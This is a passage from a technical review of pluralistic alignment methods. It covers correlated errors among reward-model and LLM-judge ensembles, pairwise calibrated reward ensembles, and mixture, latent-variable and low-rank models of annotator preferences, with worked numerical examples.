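A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the models reduces error as much as averaging

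J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an ensemble of four models was worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports similar losses among language models prompted to judge pairs of responses. Its main set of ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, making the set worth 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. If further seeds were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three independent judges, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as J grows.

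Better models also make correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern on multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

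Developers can't detect a fully shared error by comparing the ensemble members' scores. Suppose every member scores a long answer one point above a short one. The long answer may be better, or every member may have the same bias towards length, and the scores would be identical either way. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding such errors requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

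Unanimous agreement among the reward models in an ensemble is poor evidence that people agree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores match human ratings much less closely on responses that annotators disagree about.

### Values inherited from the base model

Building an ensemble's reward models from different language models gives the ensemble more variety, including in its values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings were all positively correlated but varied widely. One developer's Gemma-based model scored "love" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

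These differences don't necessarily come from annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons with identical settings. The Llama versions still ranked words about achievement and independence higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and that didn't close the gap between either family and reward models based on Qwen.

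An archive would face the same problem, since few groups of annotators supply that much data. A group with 5% of the comparisons in Community Alignment would have about 12,000. A specialist trained on those could get some of its apparent values from its base model, so an archive that mixes base models might fill cells with differences that no annotator expressed. Training each group's specialist from two base models would help show which values come from the group.

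### Matching vote shares

In Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the ensemble is supposed to disagree. Each reward model rⱼ has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. For a pair of responses A and B, the ensemble's vote share for A is

p̂ = Σⱼ αⱼ 1[rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)],

which is the total weight of the models that score A higher. If p is the share of people who prefer A, the calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses. An ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if this error is zero, and ε-pairwise calibrated if it is at most ε.

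On the founder's 70/30 pair, a single model must put all its weight on one answer. Its error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it ranks the direct answer higher and 0.49 if it ranks the cautious one higher. An ensemble with one model of each kind, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, has no error. With equal weights, the ensemble's error would be 0.04, still lower than the best single model's.

The minimum of 0.09 depends on counting each model's preference as a full vote. A pooled Bradley-Terry model predicts the 70/30 split correctly, so it would have no error if its predicted probability were counted instead. However, training on the pooled model produces a single policy, which may almost always give the direct answer. With two separate models, developers can train two policies and show users both answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight.

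The last option reproduces the 70/30 split only if each policy reliably gives the answer its reward model prefers. With a strong KL penalty, each policy might do so only 88% of the time. The direct answer would then appear in 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12% ≈ 65% of responses. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this gap and define calibration on the reward models to keep the mathematics tractable.

### How many models calibration requires

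Under the paper's assumptions, a perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, because it could contain one reward model for every person. For a single prompt with m possible responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models are enough, which is 46 for ten responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a pairwise calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even when developers know every vote share exactly, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. The task is hard because each model must rank the responses consistently. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 270%, but any consistent ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences, so the shares from a population of consistent people can't exceed 200%. With many responses, checking for all such conflicts becomes as hard as the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is to order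 the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

Approximate calibration takes few models, however many people there are. The proof uses k people drawn at random and gives each person's reward model a weight of 1/k. On a pair with a true vote share of p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one ensemble must do as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are enough for a squared error of ε. A squared error of 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points, takes at most 25 models.

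On a 70/30 pair, an ensemble of three randomly drawn people's reward models has an expected error of 0.07, below the single-model minimum of 0.09. But the theorem only guarantees that a good small ensemble exists. Developers can't build one by drawing people at random, because they don't have anyone's complete reward model.

### Pruning outliers

A calibrated ensemble could include a model with views that most people find unacceptable. To exclude such models, Halpern and colleagues measure each model's disagreement score, D, which is the chance that it and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different responses. If D_min is the lowest score that any model could achieve, a model is an outlier when

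D > βD_min + (β + 1)√ε,

where developers choose β, which must be at least 2. In an ε-calibrated ensemble, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. Developers can remove them all and keep the error below (√ε + 1/(β − 1))², using only the ensemble's own predictions.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated ensemble has one model for a 95% majority and one for a 5% minority. On disputed pairs, the majority's model disagrees with 5% of people and the minority's model with 95%, a ratio of 19. With β = 11, a model is an outlier if its ratio is above 11, so in this two-group case the model for any minority smaller than about 8% is an outlier. Removing the minority's model leaves that group with no model of its own, but raises the error on disputed pairs only from 0 to 0.0025, well within the guaranteed limit of 0.01.

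The score measures how unusual a view is, not whether it's harmful. Like any filter based on pooled agreement, it can rank a minority's model below one that chooses at random. In this example, that happens if the two groups disagree on more than about 53% of all pairs.

The theorem is also of little use for moderately calibrated ensembles. With ε = 0.01 and β = 11, the threshold is at least 1.2, but a disagreement score can't exceed 1, so no model could count as an outlier.

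### Fitting each model to the remaining error

To build an ensemble in practice, Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time:

1. Train the first model on the vote shares, so that its Bradley-Terry probability for a 70/30 pair is close to 0.7.
2. Calculate the residual for each pair, which is the true vote share minus the ensemble's current share.
3. Train a new model to match the residuals.
4. Recalculate all the weights to minimise the error, then return to step 2.

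On the founder's pair, the first model prefers the direct answer, so the ensemble's share for that answer is 1 and the residual is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. A probability can't be negative, so the new model comes closest to the residual by outputting 0, which means it prefers the cautious answer. Weighting the first model 0.7 and the new model 0.3 then removes the error.

The published loss depends on which response comes first in a pair. If the order is random, the loss on average trains the new model towards a probability of 0.5 plus the residual, which is 0.2 for the direct answer in this example. On a pair where everyone agrees with the first model, the residual is 0 and the target is 0.5, so the new model learns no preference. Later members might therefore be unreliable on questions that nobody disputes. An archive that used accuracy on undisputed comparisons as its fitness would select against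 this weakness.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |

On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than any single model could achieve with full votes. The improvement tapered off at about six models.

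This comparison is demanding in one respect, because the single-model minimum is calculated for a model that always picks the winner of the held-out vote, which no real model could do. But Halpern and colleagues don't compare their ensembles with the probabilities from one model trained on vote shares. Such a model might also beat the minimum, so the experiment doesn't show that several models predict vote shares better than one.

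Having few votes per pair also limits how low the measured error can go. When four annotators vote on a pair with a true split of 70/30, their vote share is often 50% or 100%. Even a perfect ensemble would have an average measured error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4 ≈ 0.05 on such a pair.

PersonalLLM uses ten reward models as its "annotators", so the largest test concerns disagreement between models. Some of that disagreement may come from the reward models' base models rather than from people.

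To check that the members differed, the researchers had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They concluded that the members had distinct preferences, though those in the Reddit ensemble, which dealt only with summaries, were the most similar. A low correlation could also come from models that rank responses partly at random, so it isn't evidence of different values by itself.

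The members' favourite responses suggest fairly mild differences. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models all favoured cautious, neutral answers that varied mainly in length and emphasis. For one about which sport is hardest, the first and fifth models picked the same response. However, all the candidates for a prompt came from one language model, so the members might have differed more with more varied responses to choose from.

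### Proportions versus presence

Calibration and quality-diversity search treat small groups differently. Suppose 97% of people prefer the direct answer and 3% the cautious one. An ensemble with no model for the 3% has a squared error of only 0.03² = 0.0009 on that pair, compared with 0.09 for ignoring the minority in a 70/30 split. Training that minimises squared error will therefore usually correct errors on pairs with larger minorities first. Drawing 25 people at random guarantees an expected squared error of at most 0.01, but 47% of such draws would include nobody from the 3% group.

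An archive could keep the cautious model no matter how few people that model represents, but it doesn't specify how much weight each model should get. Choosing between a direct and a cautious model with equal probability would give an error of 0.22 on the 97/3 pair, far worse than leaving the cautious model out.

Developers could combine the two methods by using a search to find the models and vote shares to set their weights. Once the models are fixed, the best weights are easy to compute by least squares, and Halpern and colleagues already do this each time they add a model. A rare view would keep its model in the archive, with a weight near its share of the population. But with only a few votes per pair, a weight of 3% would be hard to distinguish from zero.

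### Calibrated models without matching people

As in the earlier example with three ranked responses, perfectly calibrated models may match no one. This can have a large effect on annotator coverage. Suppose annotators answer equal numbers of contested questions about religion and money, and the vote is 70/30 on every question. 40% of the annotators agree with the majority on both topics, 30% disagree with it only on religion, and 30% disagree with it only on money.

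An ensemble that gives a weight of 0.7 to a model that always sides with the majority and 0.3 to one that always sides with the minority would be perfectly calibrated. But nobody sides with the minority on both topics, and 60% of people side with it on one. Each model matches these people's choices only half the time, so annotator coverage at a 65% threshold is 40%. Three models that matched the real groups, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, would also be perfectly calibrated, but their annotator coverage would be 100%.

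Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for any calibrated ensemble instead of trying to recover the real groups. They argue that people's preferences depend heavily on context and that demographic groups explain only part of the variation. They also prefer small ensembles to a model for each person, partly because extreme personalisation can create echo chambers.

This approach is reasonable when a system only has to reproduce the range of public opinion on each question, because then it doesn't matter whether any one person holds all of a model's views. It's less suitable for steerable pluralism, because someone who shares the minority's view on religion but not on money would have to switch models whenever the topic changed.

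## Mixture and latent-variable models of annotators

A pairwise calibrated ensemble can match every vote share without matching any one person's preferences, because it doesn't use information about which choices came from the same annotator. Mixture models use this information to infer a few types of annotator, and fit a reward model to each type. Latent-variable models replace the types with a list of numbers for each person, so people can differ by degrees. Both learn by gradient descent from the same data that a quality-diversity archive would need, so they are the main alternatives to it.

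### The likelihood of linked choices

Suppose there are K types, type k makes up a share πₖ of annotators, and rₖ is its reward model. The likelihood of the data is

Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ σ(rₖ(yᵢⱼ⁺) − rₖ(yᵢⱼ⁻)),

where yᵢⱼ⁺ is the response that person i chose in comparison j, yᵢⱼ⁻ is the response they rejected, and σ gives the Bradley-Terry probability. For each type, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all of a person's choices. It then averages over the types according to their shares, and multiplies the results for all the people.

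The model assigns each person one type for all their choices, because the product over those choices is inside the sum over types. Choices that tend to be made by the same people can therefore reveal a type. Without a record of who made each comparison, the data contain only vote shares.

### Expectation-maximisation

Assigning people to types requires reward models, but training those models requires knowing who belongs to which type. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two tasks:

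1. Start with K different reward models and a guess at the shares.
2. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type, given their choices.
3. Retrain each type's reward model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type. Set each type's share to its average probability across people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

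Suppose type A makes up 80% of annotators and type B 20%. A new person makes three choices, each with probability 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B. The two types' scores are

A: 0.8 × 0.3³ = 0.0216, and B: 0.2 × 0.7³ = 0.0686.

The probability of B is 0.0686 / (0.0216 + 0.0686) ≈ 0.76. In the next training step, this person's comparisons count with weight 0.76 for B's reward model and 0.24 for A's. Each choice multiplies the odds of B by 7/3, so the probability of B is 37% after one choice, 58% after two and 95% after five.

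### The first mixtures in RLHF

Economists have long used similar models to find groups of consumers with different tastes. Two papers from 2024 applied the idea to RLHF. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler form of EM that assigns each person entirely to the type whose reward model best predicts their choices. This method ignores how common each type is, so it would assign the person in the example to type B after a single choice, even though the full calculation still favours type A.

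In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, 30 with one set of preferences and 30 with another. The researchers set the number of types to two, and by the fourth round EM had assigned every annotator to the correct type.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a single reward model on pooled data. With equal groups, it predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, these figures became 71.6% and 42.0%. The paper doesn't report how well EM recovers the types when the groups are so unequal.

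They then trained one policy to serve both groups by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest reward and updating the policy to raise that reward. On one dataset, this policy beat the original language model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A policy trained on a pooled reward model with equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

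Finding the lowest reward also assumes that the groups' scores are comparable, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee. A shared policy works best when the groups' wishes are compatible. In a smaller test, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short, positive review satisfied both.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed the choice between one model per person and one per group. A pooled model is biased for people with unusual preferences, while a separate model per person has too little data. Their first solution learns features of responses from everyone's data and fits only a few weights for each person. Their second sorts people into clusters and fits one set of weights per cluster. They prove how much data each approach needs, assuming that the true rewards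 fit this form and that people's weights vary in every direction.

### Variational preference learning

Types force people into separate groups. Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, gives each person a code z, which is a list of numbers. One neural network, the encoder, reads a few of the person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution q over codes. A second network scores responses given the code. Training maximises

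E[log p(choice | responses, z)] − KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards codes that help predict the person's choices. The second keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard one, p(z), which discourages overfitting.

All the users were simulated. In the Pets dataset, two users rank four animals and disagree about the middle two. The other datasets use existing ratings of chatbot responses, and each user cares about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. The middle column is for Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model, which outputs a range of scores.

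| Dataset and language model | Pooled model | Range of scores | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Two types of user (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Four types of user (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
| Two types of user (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |

Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed, so with two user types a pooled model could do no better than chance. VPL still beat the other models when 25% of a new user's answers were reversed, but did no better than the pooled model when 50% were.

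Rewards for different codes had very different scales, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. The researchers fixed this by replacing each score with the probability that the response would beat others. Reward models from an archive would need a similar correction before anyone compared or combined their scores.

### When the model ignores the code

A reward model can learn to predict choices from the text alone and ignore the code, and VPL then becomes an ordinary pooled model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happened on the datasets with two and four types of user, where the codes of different types merged into a single cluster. Poddar and colleagues had found separate clusters with two types, so the outcome evidently depends on the model and training. Even on the simple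 Pets data, the code worked with Llama-3.2-3B but failed with the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

Kim and Kim test for this failure by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a person's comparisons, which creates an imaginary annotator with the opposite preferences. If the code hardly changes, it contains no information about what the person prefers. When VPL worked, the average code changed sign and its variance stayed the same. Their method adds a loss that encourages this pattern, and they report less collapse and better predictions.

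### Prototypes and shared reward functions

*PAL* (2024) represents each person by an "ideal point", which is a blend of K learned prototypes with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It predicts that the person will prefer whichever response is closer to this point. A reimplementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) multiplies the response's features by the ideal point instead of measuring distance.

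As in the work of Cai and colleagues, low-rank methods give each person a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, called bases. If e is a list of features that a language model computes for a response, person u's reward is

rᵤ = eᵀVwᵤ,

where each column of V is one basis and wᵤ holds the person's weights. With V fixed, finding a new person's weights is an ordinary logistic regression.

*LoRe* (2025) requires nonnegative weights that sum to 1. With a single basis for directness, the model would then have to represent everyone as preferring direct answers. Allowing negative weights would let the same basis also represent people who prefer caution.

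*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested the approach on 84 users played by language models, each with two assigned traits, such as a taste for long or short answers. Its method needs several users to judge the same prompts, so it couldn't use PRISM's data directly.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes using personal reward models as a jury that votes on a system's responses, and updating the jury as society's values change. New jurors answer a small set of questions, while the bases stay fixed. Freedman simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 91%, 86% and 90% of response pairs correctly for the three centuries, respectively.

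This is a favourable test, because Freedman set the six bases by hand and generated the choices from them. It shows that 20 answers can be enough to find a person's weights when the bases are right, but not that someone could find the right bases from real data.

### Results with real annotators

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, including Freedman, have since run that harder test. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), they split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. Removing the personal part shows how much it contributed to accuracy.

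On 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 response pairs each, the original reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and the fitted model predicted about 67%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared part. The result was the same for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs. On PRISM, a person's own fitted model predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen person's model.

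The researchers also fitted personal weights for 60 new annotators. With five pairs each, this lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared part alone. With up to 50 pairs the loss disappeared, but the personal weights never improved accuracy over the shared part.

The method works when annotators have strong personal preferences. On simulated annotators, personal models were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a shared model. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's response features, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a preference of that strength.

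Weaker preferences could still have gone unnoticed, but probably not large ones. If the personal part raised accuracy by 20 points on a tenth of Community Alignment's comparisons, overall accuracy would rise by 2 points, far more than the observed change. A more serious possibility is that the features leave out what people disagree about, since they came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. The artificial preference doesn't test this, because the researchers put it directly into the features.

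LoRe reached only 61% accuracy on the same Community Alignment data, below the original reward model, despite fitting 99.5% of its training choices. Its published accuracies are higher, but the LoRe team told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in data preparation had affected those results. The bug may also have affected LoRe's finding that VPL and PAL barely improved when new users supplied more examples.

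Clustering real annotators has produced similarly small gains. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used Park and colleagues' method to cluster 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while separate models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. The paper doesn't give the pooled model's accuracy on each cluster, so even this small difference could reflect one cluster being easier to predict.

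The clusters may be noise. The highest similarity the researchers list between two people's codes is 0.80 for codes of eight numbers and 0.45 for codes of 16. If the codes were random, the most similar of the 210 possible pairs would typically score about 0.8 and 0.6, respectively.

### Adjusting for each person's rating scale

People who rate responses from 0 to 100 use the scale differently, even when they agree about which response is better. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this without retraining the reward model. It predicts a person's rating as αr + β, where r is the pooled reward model's score, α stretches or compresses the scale, and β raises or lowers it.

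Estimates based on a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves them towards the population average, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate has the same form as Hu and Tang's formula for lucky scores:

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the true variance between people and V is the error variance of the estimate. Suppose offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual ratings have random errors of 20 points. With five ratings, V is 400/5 = 80, so the weight is 100/180, or 56%. Someone who seems to rate 18 points above average gets an adjustment of 10 points.

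For 1,394 real PRISM participants, using one scale for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Estimating each person's scale separately reduced the error to 23.7, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.58% lower than with the single scale. Shrinkage improved on the single scale once a person had supplied at least five ratings, but it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people.

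Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34% because PEBS doesn't change rankings. It would still rank the direct answer first for someone who prefers the cautious one. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which carry no information about values. An archive that compares predicted ratings could misclassify these differences in scale as different preferences.

### Response times

Another approach is to give a transformer a new person's choices as examples and have it predict the next one, without retraining. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue that choices alone are not enough for this when the person differs from everyone in the training data, even with unlimited examples. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that converts average choices into preferences with one fixed linear rule. Logistic regression can recover a linear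 reward function from enough choices, so the proof doesn't show that the choices lack the necessary information.

Their solution is to record how long people take to choose, since decisions tend to be faster when the preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the score gap between two options equals

½ × average choice / average response time,

with choices coded as +1 and −1.

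Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated users unlike those in training, but lowered it slightly on familiar users, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 real people choosing between foods. After 16 examples from unfamiliar people, accuracy was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without.

Response time could indicate how strong a preference is, which pairwise votes leave out, as in the Pell Grant example. But choosing between chatbot responses involves reading them, so the time would also depend on their length and how carefully the person reads.

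### Failures of mixture models

Developers must choose the number of types. A mixture with two types would have to merge two of the three groups in the earlier example about religion and money. If it merges the 40% who always side with the majority and the 30% who dissent only on religion, their shared model will predict the majority's answer to every contested religious question and be wrong for the 30%. Adding types leaves less data for each, and no number is right if people vary continuously, as the Community Alignment survey suggests.

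EM can also get stuck. If the reward models start out identical, every person has the same probabilities of being assigned to each model, so every model trains on the same weighted data and the models stay identical. With the all-or-nothing assignment in MaxMin-RLHF, a model that starts out better for everyone is assigned everyone, leaving the others with no data. The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, which multiplies the compute needed.

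Large groups can absorb small ones. Suppose 95 annotators belong to type A and five to type B, and EM assigns each person a 95% probability of being their true type. The five B annotators contribute a total weight of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 to B's reward model, and the 95 A annotators contribute the same amount, 95 × 0.05 = 4.75. Half the weight in B's training data therefore comes from A annotators, which makes B's model more like A's and the next round of assignments less accurate.

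More comparisons per person would reduce these errors. If two types are equally common and differ as much as in the first example, assigning people by three choices misclassifies 22% of them, and using 15 choices reduces this to 5%. Both counts include only choices on which the types differ. Cai and colleagues had about six conversations per person in PRISM. The Reddit data had about 3,750 labelled pairs per person, but came from only 40 people and covered only summaries.

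### Comparison with an archive

Nobody appears to have tested a mixture model and an archive of reward models on the same annotators, so the comparison is based on how they work.

Both need several choices per person. If an archive's agreement descriptor uses clusters from a mixture model that has merged a small group into a larger one, the archive has no axis for the small group either. If personal preferences can't be detected in the available features, as Eldagla and colleagues found, a search using the same features and choices has little to select for.

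Mixture models should usually need less compute than quality-diversity search because they use gradients, which give the direction to change every weight to improve the predictions. Testing a mutation shows only whether one random change helped. Eight bases over Eldagla and colleagues' 4,096 features have 32,768 trainable parameters, plus eight for each person, whereas EvoPref evolved about 6.8 million per adapter. An archive could evolve just the eight weights with little compute, but ordinary regression already finds the best weights for a given group. Evolution has a clearer role when the goal has no useful gradient, such as when people judge a finished policy.

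A quality-diversity archive can protect a reward model specialized to a small group if it has a suitable niche for it, while in a mixture the group's influence depends on how much data it supplies. But a mixture estimates how common each type of annotator is, which an archive doesn't.

The methods also match new people to models differently. A mixture model computes the probability that a person belongs to each type, VPL's encoder produces a code for the person, and low-rank methods fit a few weights. With an archive, we can choose the elite that best predicts the person's answers, but the match may be due to chance.

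Developers could apply the mixture's rule to an archive by treating the finished elites as types, keeping their reward models fixed, and using EM only to estimate their shares. This problem is much easier and has no inferior local optima. Elites that represent nobody should get shares near zero, and developers could then use a new person's answers to estimate the probability that this person belongs to each remaining type.

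The choice of questions matters for every method. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues asked the questions expected to reveal the most about a user's code, and needed only half as many to match the performance of randomly chosen questions.

Using shares makes lucky matches less likely but rare preferences harder to recognise. In the first example, type B became more likely than not after two choices because it made up 20% of people. If it made up 1%, the same person would need to make six such choices. Showing users answers from several models and letting them pick one would avoid this delay, but it would require more effort from them.
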